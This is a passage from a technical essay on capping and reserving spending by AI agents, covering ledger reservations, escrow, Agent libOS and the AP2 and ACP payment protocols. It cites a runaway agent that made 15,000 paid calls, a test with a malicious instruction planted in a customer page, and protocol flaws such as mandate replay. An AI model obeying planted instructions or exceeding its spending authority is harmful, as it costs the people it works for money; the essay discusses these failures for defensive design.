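The compiler can't determine what a call will cost, so the cap depends on a good estimate and on subtraction done while the program runs. Khan's default method typically reserves four to six times the actual cost, which ties up money until the call finishes. Estimates can also be too low, because reasoning models produce hidden text before they answer, and providers may bill for more of it than the usual output limit covers.

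A four-line Python counter using the same estimates kept a single agent within its budget just as reliably. The affine type adds value over the counter when several agents share a program and a developer may forget the lock. Even then, it limits only spending that goes through it. If one of an agent's tools calls the provider directly, the call adds to the bill without changing the budget value.

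### What survives a pause

Neither protection extends to another running program. The Python lock is an object in the program's memory and disappears when the program stops. If two copies of the program start later, each has its own lock, which doesn't keep the other copy out. Rust's check covers only how one program uses its own values. Khan states that the budget exists in a single process and that sharing it between processes would need a separate reservation service.

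Saving a balance to disk takes it outside the compiler's protection. Suppose a Rust program has $700 left, writes that figure to a file and stops:

1. On Monday worker 1 reads the file and creates a budget of $700.
2. Worker 2 reads the same file and creates another budget of $700.
3. Each worker spends $600. Together they spend $1,200.

Both programs compile, because neither copied a budget value in memory. The file contains an ordinary number, which any program with access can read repeatedly. Khan limits which parts of a program may create a budget, which makes the code that loads the balance easier to find and review. But that code can't determine from the file alone whether another worker has already loaded the balance.

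A single worker can make the same mistake after a rollback, because its checkpoint still shows $700.

A crash can lose a reservation too. Suppose the locked Python program reserves 31 units in memory, sends its call and crashes before saving anything. The provider still charges 23 units, but the restored balance doesn't reflect the charge. Recording the reservation in the ledger before the call prevents this, as long as no restarted worker releases it too early.

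A resumed agent therefore has to reserve money from the ledger before it spends, even if its own code has an excellent lock.

### Races and runaway loops

Locks and affine types deal with agents that spend at the same time. A lone agent can also overspend by repeating an expensive call. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes such a case from a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. An accounting agent entered a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to paid services in less than an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions that were under way.

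Churchill (2026) gives a fuller, second-hand account in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, on the blog of a company that runs its own agents. In this version, the agent found a corrupted entry in a financial-services firm's accounts, and the tool it used to format the entry failed. The agent kept trying to correct it. Each attempt was a reasonable response to the last failure, but nothing limited the number of attempts.

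A race between agents usually has a smaller maximum cost. Suppose N agents share a budget, each has at most one call in progress, and each call costs c. The agents check the recorded balance before a call and record the cost afterwards. If they start a call only when the recorded balance can cover it, then:

overspend ≤ (N − 1) × c

At the last successful check, the recorded balance is at least c, the cost of one call. At most N calls are then in progress, and together they can cost up to N × c. The budget covers at least one of them, so the overspend is at most (N − 1) × c. For Khan's three children, that limit is 46 units (2 × 23), and they overspent by 9. The limit grows with the price of each action, so ten agents placing $600 orders could overspend by as much as $5,400.

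Without a cap, a loop's cost is limited only by how fast the agent works and how long it takes somebody to stop it. The accounting agent's figures work out to 250 calls a minute at about $3.33 each, or roughly $830 a minute.

The two problems need different remedies. A lock wouldn't have helped the accounting agent, because no other agent was competing with it. A spending cap would have limited the loss, but if the budget were shared, the agent could still have left nothing for the others. A limit on repeated attempts would have stopped it sooner. Churchill recommends setting a total budget, limiting the rate of calls, and having an agent ask a person for help when it can't resolve an error.

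Khan's catalogue also has more entries for retry loops (27) than for shared-budget races (11). Although the classification is uncertain, a company that fixed only its locks would still be exposed to retry loops, a common cause of overspending.

### Limits that stop spending

Many products offer budget controls, but some only report what an agent has spent. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), for example, advises security teams to set alerts for unusual patterns in the amount of text a model reads and writes, which can help them notice an attack or a fault. But the agent keeps spending until a person or another program responds.

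Khan compared several controls on an agent caught in a retry loop, with a budget of two cents. Three agent toolkits, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited the number of steps or turns. Two other controls tracked the cost but checked it only after each call. All five exceeded the budget in all 30 trials. Khan's software never exceeded it, because it refused any call whose estimated cost didn't fit within the budget. As in the experiment with three children, the trials were nearly identical, so the result shows how the controls work, not how often they fail.

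Limits on steps are a poor substitute for limits on money, because one step can cost far more than another. In a related test across several providers, step limits allowed overshoots of up to 1,395% of the cap. Checks made after each call keep spending much closer to the cap, because they let one call go over and then block the next. That overshoot is small if a call costs a few dollars, but it may be unacceptable if the call that goes over is a large purchase.

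The accounting agent's speed shows how much the timing matters. If it had spent steadily, a $1,000 limit would have worked out roughly as follows:

| Control | Spent before the agent stops |
|---|---|
| Check before each call | $1,000 |
| Check after each call | $1,003 |
| Alert at $1,000, and a person stops the agent 10 minutes later | $9,300 |
| Automatic stop based on a billing count that is 15 minutes old | $13,500 |

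The 10 and 15 minutes are only examples, but they show that an automatic stop can do worse than an alert if it relies on old figures. As with Parakhin's revocation messages, the excess is the agent's speed multiplied by the delay. The count can also be incomplete. Khan notes that a program that cancels a model's reply partway through may never receive the final usage figure, although the provider may still charge for the work.

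*Everyone is navigating AI security in real time — even Google* (2026) relays reports from The Register about Google Cloud customers with unexpected bills. One developer in Sydney believed he had a $250 spending cap but woke up to charges of about 17,000 Australian dollars after somebody misused his access key. This wasn't an agent's mistake, but a company with a looping agent would face the same problem if it relied on a cap that didn't stop the spending. The company should test the cap with a small amount before relying on it for a large one.

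An agent's own code can't avoid provider-side limits that halt spending, but these limits are often too broad to use alone. An account-wide limit can't give each agent its own share, and it doesn't count spending with other providers. Khan recommends using provider-side limits as an outer cap, with a separate check for each agent inside it.

An agent's spending total also needs to carry over when the agent restarts. Suppose the software stops the accounting agent at $1,000, and a monitoring program treats the stop as a crash. If the monitoring program restarts the agent with its counter at zero, the agent can spend another $1,000 on the same corrupted entry after each restart. Keeping the total in the ledger prevents this extra spending. Recording why the agent stopped lets the monitoring program leave it off until somebody has fixed the entry.

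## Reserving and dividing a shared budget: escrow and Agent libOS

A ledger that records only completed purchases can't prevent two agents from counting on the same money. It also has to record what agents have set aside but not yet paid. If S is the amount spent, R the total of all open reservations, r the new request and C the cap, the ledger should accept the request only when:

S + R + r ≤ C

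The ledger has to test this condition and add r to R in one atomic step, so that no other request can come in between. Suppose A has spent $300 and reserves $600 for a set of desks, and the supplier charges $560. The ledger then settles the reservation, also in one atomic step, by removing $600 from R and adding $560 to S, which frees the other $40. If A drops the purchase before sending the order, the ledger removes the $600 from R and leaves S unchanged.

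None of these steps can push S + R above the cap as long as the price never exceeds the reservation. The company's payment service can enforce that by refusing any charge above the reserved amount until A has reserved the difference. Two other problems are harder to prevent: the manager may lower the cap after the ledger has accepted a reservation, or a payment may go through after the ledger has released the money reserved for it. Both become more likely when an agent pauses.

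The ledger must also count the quantity that the budget is meant to limit. Heng's first budget guard made no difference because it tracked a separate count that the task already limited. The teams issued between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20. A purchasing ledger would have the same fault if it added up catalogue prices but left out tax and delivery.

### O'Neil's escrow method

Database designers had a similar problem with transactions that had to wait for a person. O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986) describes an order clerk who tells a customer that a quantity of widgets is available. When the customer agrees to buy, the clerk finds that another order has taken them. The usual protection was to lock the stock record until the transaction ended, but then nobody else could sell widgets while the customer was deciding.

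An earlier method, Fast Path, avoided the long lock by testing the stock twice, once when the program asked for it and again when it completed the order. The first test reserved no stock, so the order could still fail at the end. An agent that reads the balance on Friday and rechecks it on Monday runs the same risk. It won't overspend if the recheck and the purchase are one step, but the purchase may fail because the money has already been spent.

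O'Neil's method sets aside a quantity and leaves the rest of the record open to others. It builds on an earlier proposal by Reuter, in which the database tracks the lowest and highest values that the stock could still reach, since each open transaction may either finish or fail. A request to take stock succeeds only if the lowest value can cover it. This is a slightly simplified version of O'Neil's example:

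| Event | Lowest possible stock | Highest possible stock |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Order 1 sets aside 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Order 2 sets aside 20 | 30 | 100 |
| A return of 30 begins | 30 | 130 |
| Order 1 completes | 30 | 80 |
| Order 2 fails | 50 | 80 |
| The return completes | 80 | 80 |

For a budget, the lowest value is C − S − R, the money that any agent may reserve now. The highest is C − S, the money that would be free if every open reservation ended without a purchase. A refund, like the return in the table, raises the highest value as soon as the supplier promises it, but B can't spend it until it arrives.

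A refused agent can also use the two values to decide whether to try again. If B asks for more than the highest value, the remaining budget can't cover the request. If its request falls between the two, it may succeed once another agent releases a reservation. O'Neil recommends reporting the refusal immediately, because programs that wait can end up waiting for each other, and detecting such a deadlock can take impractically long. The program can then look for another item, join a queue or ask a person.

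A reservation also has to survive a crash. O'Neil's method lets the program mark a request as recoverable, and the database then writes it to disk before confirming it. After a crash, the database cancels the ordinary reservations of unfinished transactions and keeps the recoverable ones. An agent that pauses for a weekend needs the recoverable kind. But the database restores only the reservation, and the program has to restore its own place in the work. If A's saved state doesn't include the reservation's number, A may try to reserve another $600 on Monday, and the request will fail because A's earlier reservation still holds the money. The ledger can avoid this by storing an identifier for the purchase with each reservation and returning the existing reservation when A asks again.

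### Dividing the budget in advance

With a shared ledger, every purchase depends on a system that may be slow or unreachable. The company could instead divide the $1,000 into fixed quotas that add up to the cap. Heng calls these escrow quotas, although in O'Neil's escrow method all requests draw on one shared quantity.

Suppose A gets $600 and B gets $400. A spends $300 on Friday and pauses. B can spend its $400 over the weekend without contacting anyone, and the total can't pass $1,000. But if B spends its $400 and then finds a $200 printer, it can't buy the printer, even though the company has $300 left, because all of that money belongs to A's quota.

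Each quota still needs its own small ledger outside the agent's checkpoint, so that a rollback can't restore money the agent has already spent.

Heng tried fixed quotas on the team task with 20 command runs, giving 14 to the executor and 6 to the verifier. None of the five trials exceeded the limit. The teams made slightly more progress than those with a shared ledger, averaging 0.960 out of 1 against 0.874, but the ledger trials included an extra sign-off check, so the quotas may not explain the difference. Another version refused any command that would leave fewer than five runs. It also stayed within the limit, but left some runs unused. These trials didn't include a long pause or a network failure, where the choice between a ledger and quotas matters most.

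A bounded counter makes quotas more flexible. It is a shared number that several replicas (copies of a database on different machines) can change separately without letting the total pass a limit. Each replica holds rights to spend part of the budget, and it can transfer unused rights to another:

rights held = starting share + received − given − spent

Across all replicas, completed transfers cancel out, so the rights add up to the cap minus total spending. Because no replica may let its own rights fall below zero, total spending can't exceed the cap. While a transfer is on its way, the giver has deducted it but the receiver hasn't yet added it, so a delay can only reduce the money available to spend.

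Replicas record transfers as running totals, such as "A has given B $200 so far", and keep the largest total they have received. If that message reaches B twice, the second copy doesn't increase B's budget. A's record of its transfers also has to survive a rollback.

| | Shared ledger | Fixed quotas | Quotas with transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination for each purchase | Reserve, then settle | None | None until an agent needs more |
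| When the network fails | An agent that can't reach the ledger can't reserve money | Each agent can spend its own quota | Each agent can spend its rights but can't get more |
| Money stranded with an idle agent | Only what it has reserved | Its whole unspent quota | Its unspent rights, until somebody transfers them |

While A is paused, B can receive some of A's rights only if something still running can transfer them. A database that holds the rights and keeps running can do this, but if A's own process holds them, B has to wait until A resumes on Monday.

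For purchases, a shared ledger is probably the better choice. Agents place few orders, and a short delay matters less than leaving hundreds of dollars stuck in one agent's quota. Quotas make more sense for frequent small charges, such as calls to a language model. The company can combine the two by giving each agent a $20 quota for model calls and requiring a reservation for every order.

### How Agent libOS reserves and settles

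Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime, the software that runs agents and carries out their actions, with a detailed procedure for reservations. Its budgets count things such as model calls, tokens of text, bytes and processor time. Zhang notes that the model-usage counters don't represent a provider's bill or the money spent, but a purchasing ledger could follow the same steps:

1. **Preflight check.** The runtime checks whether the action could fit within the budget. This check holds nothing, so another agent may use the remaining budget a moment later. It only saves work on actions that have no chance of fitting.
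2. **Reservation.** In one database transaction, the runtime checks the agent's permission again, reserves the most that the action could use, and records what it is about to do. It hasn't sent the action to any outside service yet.
3. **Action.** Just before sending the request, the runtime rechecks the permission and other details that may have changed, such as the registered identity of the service.
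4. **Outcome.** The runtime records whether the action succeeded, failed or has an unknown result.
5. **Settlement.** The runtime charges the measured use and frees the rest of the reservation.

If the runtime crashes between these steps, what it can establish afterwards determines the charge:

| What the runtime can establish | What it does with the reservation |
|---|---|
| The action certainly never started | Releases all of it |
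| The action started, and a measurement of its use exists | Charges the measured amount |
| The action may have started, and no better measurement exists | Charges the full reserved amount |

The runtime never treats a missing reply, a timeout or a dead process as proof that the action didn't happen. When it restarts, it doesn't resend an action whose result is unknown. If the developer has set up a receipt lookup for that service, the runtime can use it. Otherwise the result stays unknown, and the runtime can flag the task for a person.

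The runtime can record an action's result and its charge separately. If the action succeeds but the accounting fails, the runtime can't undo the action, so it keeps the unsettled reservation and deals with it during recovery. A purchasing ledger needs the same rule, because an error in its database doesn't cancel a bank payment.

Every charge in Zhang's design also counts against the agent's parent process and every process above it. Suppose the counters held dollars, the parent had a limit of $1,000, and its children A and B each had a limit of $700. If A uses $600, B can use only the parent's remaining $400, and the runtime refuses a $500 charge even though B's own limit would allow it. The children's limits can add up to more than the parent's because the parent's limit applies to their combined use. This avoids the problem of the two buyers who each held a valid permission to order the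 same chair, and it leaves less money unused than fixed quotas do.

When the runtime creates a copy from a checkpoint, it reserves the budget saved in the checkpoint against the current parent's budget. A copy made from Friday's state therefore can't restore money that was unspent on Friday but has since been spent.

### What the Agent libOS evaluation tested

Most of Zhang's tests concern permission and recovery. In 33 scripted tasks, the runtime carried out 119 effects, none of them unauthorised, and refused no action it should have allowed. A wrapper that passed tool calls through without checking them produced 29 effects, 20 of them unauthorised. The comparison shows the effect of omitting the checks in these tasks, but it provides little evidence about competing products because Zhang made the wrapper deliberately simple.

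A recovery test stopped the software at six points in a task, and a further test covered one more case. To pass, the runtime had to make at most one outside call per action and flag any action whose result was unknown. It passed in all seven cases. In another test, the runtime found and resolved all 1,000 pending effects in a history of 100,000. These results are encouraging for a company worried about crashes, though the recovery test used simulated outside services.

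Zhang also ran 12 workflows with a real language model, and all 12 were safe and successful. In three of them, an agent had to add a new instruction after a restart and issue exactly one partial refund, while ignoring a malicious instruction planted in the customer's page. These tasks are close to what a paused purchasing agent has to do, but three runs with one model don't give a useful failure rate.

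The evaluation doesn't separately test agents competing for one budget. Zhang removed several safeguards one at a time to measure their effect, but not the budget reservation. The design gives good reason to expect the reservation to prevent races, but someone still needs to run Khan's experiment with three children on it.

### Agent A's reservation over the weekend

Return to the original $1,000 cap. On Friday A has spent $300 and wants to place a $600 order on Monday, so it reserves the money before it pauses. The outcome depends on whether the reservation lasts through the weekend:

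| When | Event | Spent | Reserved | Free | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | A reserves $600 | $300 | $600 | $100 | Accepted |
| Saturday morning | B asks for $400 | $300 | $600 | $100 | Refused |
| *If the reservation lapses:* | | | | | |
| Saturday evening | A's reservation ends | $300 | $0 | $700 | |
| Sunday | B reserves and spends $400 | $700 | $0 | $300 | Accepted |
| Monday | A asks for $600 again | $700 | $0 | $300 | Refused |

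Both versions keep total spending within the cap, unlike A's saved note, which would have allowed $1,300. They differ in which agent gets the money. With a long reservation, A can be fairly sure of being able to pay for its order, but B can't spend $400 that nobody is using. If A never resumes, the $600 stays unavailable until somebody notices. With a short reservation, B can work over the weekend, but A may find it can't pay for an order it spent Friday preparing.

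A can't renew its reservation while it is paused, but the software that scheduled its return has a record of when it should resume. If that is 9:00 on Monday, the reservation could end at 10:00. A long hold seems worthwhile when losing the purchase would be expensive, for example because the supplier's quotation expires on Monday. For ordinary office chairs, A could reserve nothing on Friday and accept the risk that the budget will be spent before it resumes.

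B can use O'Neil's two values here. On Saturday morning, $100 is free but up to $700 could become free, so B's software can queue the $400 request. If A's reservation lapses, the ledger can notify B, which then has to make a new reservation like any other agent.

A reservation keeps money available but doesn't preserve A's permission to spend it. On Monday the payment service should check in one transaction that the reservation is still open, that A's grant and approval are current, and that the order matches them.

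### When the manager lowers the cap

Suppose the reservation does last all weekend, and on Saturday the manager lowers the cap to $800. The company has already spent or reserved $900. The ledger's rule blocks every new request, since 900 + r can't be 800 or less, but it doesn't determine what happens to A's $600. The company has three choices:

| Choice | Spent | Reserved | Free | A on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
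| Cancel the reservation | $300 | $0 | $500 | Has to ask again, and can get at most $500 |
| Shrink it to $500 | $300 | $500 | $0 | Can place an order of up to $500 |
| Honour it | $300 | $600 | $0 | Can place the $600 order, which takes spending to $900 |

Cancelling A's reservation applies the new cap at once and gives B a chance at the remaining $500. Shrinking the reservation keeps that $500 for A, which helps only if A can use a smaller amount, for example by buying six $75 chairs instead of eight. It doesn't help if A needs a single $600 desk. Even when A can reduce the order, the manager's approval may cover only the original one. Honouring the reservation lets spending exceed the new cap by $100, so it suits a cut meant for future purchases.

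I would make cancellation the default for orders that nobody has sent, because the lower cap is the manager's most recent instruction. 

Once the payment service has sent an order, cancelling the reservation in the ledger doesn't bring the money back, so the company has to honour the reservation until it knows the outcome. The manager should see the open reservations on the screen for changing the cap. If several reservations are open, the company also needs a rule for which to cut first, such as the newest.

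Lowering a cap is slower with quotas. If A has $600 and B has $400, lowering the cap by $200 means taking back $200 of unspent quota. B has already spent its share in the earlier example, so all $200 must come from A. If A's own process holds the quota, the company can't be sure of the reduction until A wakes and confirms it or the quota expires. Gray and Cheriton's file server similarly had to wait for an unreachable workstation's lease to expire.

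### When a reservation expires during a payment

An expiry time works well for an agent that is asleep, but it can cause overspending when a payment is already on its way. Suppose the cap is still $1,000, B has bought nothing, and A makes a new reservation on Monday:

1. At 9:00 A reserves $600 for ten minutes.
2. At 9:09 the payment service sends the payment to the bank and gets no reply.
3. At 9:10 the reservation expires, and the ledger frees the $600.
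4. At 9:11 B reserves and spends $400. The ledger accepts this because it shows only $300 spent.
5. At 9:15 the bank completes A's payment. Total spending is now $1,300.

The overspend can be as large as the sum of all released reservations whose payments may still go through, which is $600 here. If B had spent the full $700 that appeared to be free, the total would have reached $1,600.

The company can prevent this sequence by letting the timer apply only until the payment is sent. Before contacting the bank, the payment service checks that the reservation is open and marks it as sent, in one transaction. A sent reservation no longer expires automatically, so at 9:11 the ledger rejects B's request. But if the payment got lost, the $600 stays reserved until the company finds out. Several measures can shorten that wait or make an early release less risky.

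Fencing tokens let the payment service refuse an order that arrives late. If A stalls at 9:09 and its order arrives at 9:12, after its reservation has ended, the service can refuse it. Each reservation needs its own version number, which the service compares only with that reservation's current version. Under the usual fencing rule, the service would refuse every number lower than the highest it had seen, so B's newer reservation would block A's even when both were valid. Fencing doesn't stop a payment that has already reached the bank, because the bank doesn't check the company's numbers.

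An idempotency key lets the payment service repeat the request without paying twice, as long as the bank still has the key. If the ledger releases the reservation and A reserves money again for the same purchase, the new attempt must reuse the old key. The key can't undo the first payment, and it doesn't prevent B from spending the released money in the meantime.

A grace period delays the release of reserved money after a payment times out. A day's wait would cover most slow payments, but one that took longer could still cause overspending. A longer grace period lowers that risk but doesn't remove it. If the bank enforces a deadline on each payment instruction, the ledger can safely release the money for a payment the bank hasn't accepted once the deadline has passed, with a small allowance for differences between the clocks.

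| Policy for a payment with no reply | If the payment goes through late | If it never goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | Spending can exceed the cap by up to $600 | B can use the money immediately |
| Release after a grace period | The same risk, but only for payments later than the grace period | B has to wait for the grace period to end |
| Keep it reserved, or charge it in full | Spending stays within the cap | $600 is stranded until somebody corrects the record |

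Agent libOS uses the last policy when it has no better measurement. For a purchasing ledger, this means recording the $600 as spent and adding a correction if the bank later confirms that the payment failed. This is easy to accept for a model call worth a few cents, but here it leaves B with only $100.

O'Neil defends a similar policy with the example of a company doing business on several continents, where an escrow officer moves the money for one deal into a separate account. If a hurricane or a revolution cuts off the other party, the company can keep using the rest of its money. The officer returns the escrowed money only when it is clear that the other party, acting in good faith, could not have completed the deal. O'Neil argues that this ties up no more money than the deal itself put at risk. The argument is persuasive as long as the outcome eventually becomes known. If the bank can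 neither confirm nor rule out A's payment, a person has to decide when to release the $600, and the company has to accept that the payment might still arrive.

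## Spending limits in agent payments: AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol

An outside shop or card company can't check a company's ledger as the company's own payment service can, so it needs another record of what an agent may spend. Two public protocols define such a record. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, records spending limits in signed documents. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added purchases made while the user is away (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Mandate*). The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), a beta specification that OpenAI and Stripe maintain, puts the limits in a payment token. Its version names are dates, starting with 2025-09-29.

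Suppose the manager allows agent A to spend up to $600 on a desk from Northfield. The desk costs $560 but is out of stock, so A pauses on Friday and returns on Monday. By then the price may have risen, or the manager may have cancelled the purchase.

### What the user signs in AP2

AP2 calls its signed documents mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which supplies the card details. Each mandate has an open form, which sets limits for an agent working alone, and a closed form, which records one exact purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the fields. For the desk, they could contain:

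| Term | Open mandates, Friday | Closed mandates, Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | One desk from a list of acceptable models | The checkout that Northfield has signed |
| Merchant | Northfield | Northfield |
| Amount | Up to $600 | $560 |
| Card | The company card | The company card |
| Expiry | Tuesday 18:00 | Optional |
| Signer | The manager, or the company that provides the agent | A, with its own key |

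The manager approves the open mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that a language model must not control. The open mandates also contain A's public key, so a thief who copied them would still need A's private key to sign a closed mandate.

If the agent's provider signs for the manager, the signature proves only that the provider says the manager consented. Shops and wallets then have to trust the provider to ask the manager first.

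The expiry field is optional. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and the open mandates in AP2's examples last one hour. A's mandates must last from Friday until at least Monday, so the manager's decision has much more time to go stale.

### The desk purchase under AP2

On Monday, the purchase goes through five steps:

1. Northfield creates a checkout with the current price and signs it.
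2. A creates the closed mandates, which contain a hash of that checkout, and signs them.
3. The credential provider verifies the signatures and compares the closed payment mandate with the limits in the open one. If everything matches, it releases a payment token.
4. Northfield compares the closed checkout mandate with its own checkout and with the manager's limits on goods and merchants.
5. Northfield's payment processor verifies that the payment token belongs to this checkout, and charges the card. Signed receipts go back to A.

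If the price has risen to $590, every check correctly passes, because the manager agreed to any price up to $600. If it has risen to $640, A's software should detect at step 2 that the price is over the limit. If it doesn't, the credential provider has to refuse at step 3. AP2 doesn't rely on Northfield to catch the higher price, because the protocol's standard limits for checkout mandates cover merchants and goods but not prices.

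A faulty agent could also write $600 in the payment mandate for a $640 checkout. The credential provider might miss this, since the payment mandate identifies the checkout only by its hash. Northfield or its processor would then have to notice that the payment is $40 short. AP2 requires the processor to verify that the token fits the checkout but doesn't specify how.

After a refusal, A can ask the manager to approve the exact $640 purchase. The manager then signs closed mandates directly.

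### When the manager cancels

A cancellation is harder for the others to detect. Suppose the manager cancels on Saturday in A's app, but A resumes from Friday's checkpoint with its mandates and key. The signatures are still valid, the mandates haven't expired, and $560 is within the limit. The credential provider and Northfield can both accept the purchase under AP2's verification rules, which don't include a separate check for revocation.

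AP2 recommends that the shopping agent give its user a way to manage active mandates. The current specification does not cover managing them from an outside trusted surface, such as a separate wallet app. The credential format that AP2 uses has an optional status field, which can direct a verifier to a list of revoked credentials. A company could use this field, but it would have to arrange for wallets and shops to check the list.

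The company has more control over step 2. AP2 suggests that ordinary program code check each closed mandate before signing it. If that code and A's private key are in a separate signing service, the service can look up the current grant and refuse to sign after a cancellation. This doesn't help if A's checkpoint contains a copy of the key.

The same service can help prevent A from using a mandate twice. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. After a successful purchase, the agent should reduce what the open mandate still allows, often to nothing. The service should record that change outside A's checkpoint so a rollback can't undo it.

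Protection is weaker on the payment side, where AP2 permits credential providers, card networks and payment processors to refuse overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to. Aviv and colleagues set a stricter security requirement. A verifier should refuse a closed mandate it has already accepted, and should allow several purchases under an open mandate only if the mandate's terms permit them. Without that check, A could use one $600 mandate to buy two desks.

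### Payment tokens in the Agentic Commerce Protocol

In ACP, the agent's platform asks a payment provider for a token with an "allowance". The example in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* contains six limits:

- **Reason:** one-time use
- **Maximum amount:** 10,000, which means $100 because the unit is cents
- **Currency:** US dollars
- **Checkout session:** the particular order that the token can pay for
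- **Merchant:** the shop that can use it
- **Expiry:** a date and time

When the platform completes the checkout, it forwards the token to the merchant. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the token as single-use and leaves settlement and refunds to the merchant and its payment provider.

The example request doesn't contain a signature from the user. Adyen, another payment company that supports these tokens, requires a signature on the request, but the platform creates it with a key it shares with Adyen. That signature shows who sent the request but doesn't show whether the manager agreed to $600.

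ACP's limits are records that the payment provider can look up when the merchant charges the card. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* lists a token's status, when and why it was deactivated, if it was, and the amount the merchant has captured. A provider that deactivates a token on Saturday can therefore refuse it on Monday, even if neither Northfield nor A has received notice of the change.

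Stripe's deactivation fields suggest that someone can end a token early, and *Stripe Shared Payment Tokens (SPT) Explained*, an article by the data company RisingWave, describes an instant revocation event. Revocation may be specific to Stripe. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's overview of payment delegation mentions limits, fraud signals and tokens, but not revocation. A company that uses another provider should find out how to revoke a token before relying on one over a weekend.

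### The desk purchase under ACP

The token has to name a checkout session, which is a problem when the desk is out of stock. If Northfield can keep a session open from Friday to Monday, the platform can request a $600 token on Friday. The token in Stripe's example lasts 24 hours, so the company would need a longer expiry.

On Monday A can retrieve the session and see the current price. If the price is $640 and A completes the checkout anyway, Northfield's charge exceeds the token's maximum, so the payment provider refuses it. Lago, a billing company that accepts Stripe's tokens, relies on this check instead of validating tokens in advance. Stripe rejects the payment if the token has expired or reached its limit.

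To stop the purchase, the manager needs the platform to cancel the checkout session with Northfield and deactivate the token with the payment provider. Either request should be enough if its recipient enforces it, but sending both is safer because one may get lost.

| What changed before Monday | AP2 | ACP with Friday's token |
|---|---|---|
| The price rose to $590 | Nobody objects | Nobody objects |
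| The price rose to $640 | The credential provider refuses to release a payment token | The payment provider refuses the charge |
| The permission expired | The credential provider refuses | The payment provider refuses |
| The manager cancelled, but only A's app has a record | Nobody else can notice | Nobody else can notice |
| The manager cancelled, and the app told the others | They can refuse, but AP2 doesn't define the check | Northfield can refuse the session, and the provider can refuse the token |

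If Northfield can't open a session on Friday, the platform has to save the manager's $600 limit and request the token on Monday. This removes much of ACP's advantage. A platform that has missed Saturday's cancellation will request a new token, and the payment provider will accept it because nobody has revoked it. The platform could also set the token's maximum to the checkout's $640 instead of the manager's $600, which would allow a purchase the manager never approved. The platform should therefore look up the grant before it requests any token.

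### What a signed limit proves

A valid AP2 signature shows that a particular key signed the terms and that they haven't changed since. If the key is the manager's, the signature is good evidence that the manager agreed to a desk costing up to $600. ACP's token is weaker evidence of the manager's consent, but it gives better information about the present if the provider keeps its record up to date.

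A signed mandate, like a macaroon, can't show by itself that the manager still agrees on Monday or that no other purchase has used it.

A signature also doesn't show that A understood the task or had honest information. AP2 assumes that nobody can fully prevent malicious text from misleading an agent, and uses the mandate's limits to contain the damage. A false product description could lead A to buy an unsuitable desk from Northfield for $600, and the mandates would still pass if that desk was on the manager's list.

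Aviv and colleagues list 48 such threats to AP2 and rate eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated all eight on their own test system because no complete public AP2 deployment was available. Their results show that the attacks can work, but not how often they would succeed against a shop or wallet in ordinary use.

### Totals across several purchases

AP2 can set a running total for one open payment mandate. The "budget" limit gives the maximum, and the "agent recurrence" limit permits repeated use. The credential provider must add each new amount to the amounts it has already approved:

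previous purchases + new purchase ≤ budget

With a $1,000 budget and $300 already spent, A can place a $600 order but not an $800 one. The rule has no step for subtracting refunds, so a desk the company returns may still count against the budget.

Each open mandate names one agent's key, so agents A and B would need separate mandates if they had separate keys. If the manager gives each a $1,000 budget, they can spend $2,000 between them. Giving both agents the same key would let them share one budget, but the credential provider couldn't distinguish A's purchases from B's. The AP2 specification doesn't cover passing mandates from one agent to another.

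If A has spent $300 under a $1,000 mandate and the manager wants to lower the cap to $800, the new mandate should allow only $500, because its running total starts at zero. The old mandate still allows another $700 until it expires or the credential provider agrees to refuse it.

Units are another possible source of mistakes. AP2 records purchases in whole cents, so $560 is 56,000. It also specifies whole cents for the limit on a single purchase, but gives 100.50 as an example. The budget example is 1000.00, with no unit. If the company writes 100,000 to mean $1,000 and the credential provider reads that as dollars, the agent gets a budget of $100,000. The company would be wise to test the limit with a purchase that should fail.

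ACP's one-time allowance doesn't limit total spending across purchases. Some of Stripe's tokens may cover more than one purchase, since an early version of Stripe's code library includes an amount limit that resets at a set interval. But that limit applies to a single token, so it doesn't cap the combined spending of A and B either.

A company could give both agents one card with a $1,000 limit, if its bank offers this. The bank can count every charge to the card, whichever agent or shop made it. But the bank doesn't have the company's approvals, and people may use the same card for other things, so the company still needs its own ledger.

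### Weaknesses in the specifications and code

In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether steps that a protocol allows can combine into an outcome it should prevent. They translated AP2, ACP and two other protocols into formal rules, then used a program called Tamarin to search for such sequences. They reported ten previously undocumented problems in AP2 and five in ACP.

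One of the ACP problems could affect an agent that retries after a pause. ACP's ordinary web interface requires an idempotency key when an agent completes a checkout. The MCP version makes the key optional, and in the researchers' model, repeating a request without it could cause a second payment and order. A payment provider that enforces single use should refuse to charge the same token twice, but the shop might still create a second order.

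Two of the AP2 problems are in how its code library checks mandates. The library treats two merchants as the same if their identifiers are empty and their names and websites match. It can also accept a payment mandate for the wrong final checkout if the developer supplies the hash of the open checkout mandate but not the hash of the final checkout. If the developer supplies both, the library rejects the mismatch.

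Jiang and colleagues point out that their findings don't prove that real shops are vulnerable, because a shop or payment company may have further checks. They reported the problems to the maintainers, who were still investigating or fixing several of them when the paper appeared in September 2026. AP2 version 0.2 added defences against replay after researchers found that agents could reuse mandates in version 0.1.

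### Card holds and late charges

If A pays by card, a successful check may only place a hold on the money. Card payments often have two stages. First the merchant asks the card's issuer to approve the amount, and the issuer reduces the card's available credit by that amount but doesn't pay the merchant yet. The merchant then captures the payment, usually when it ships the goods, and can normally take all or part of the held amount.

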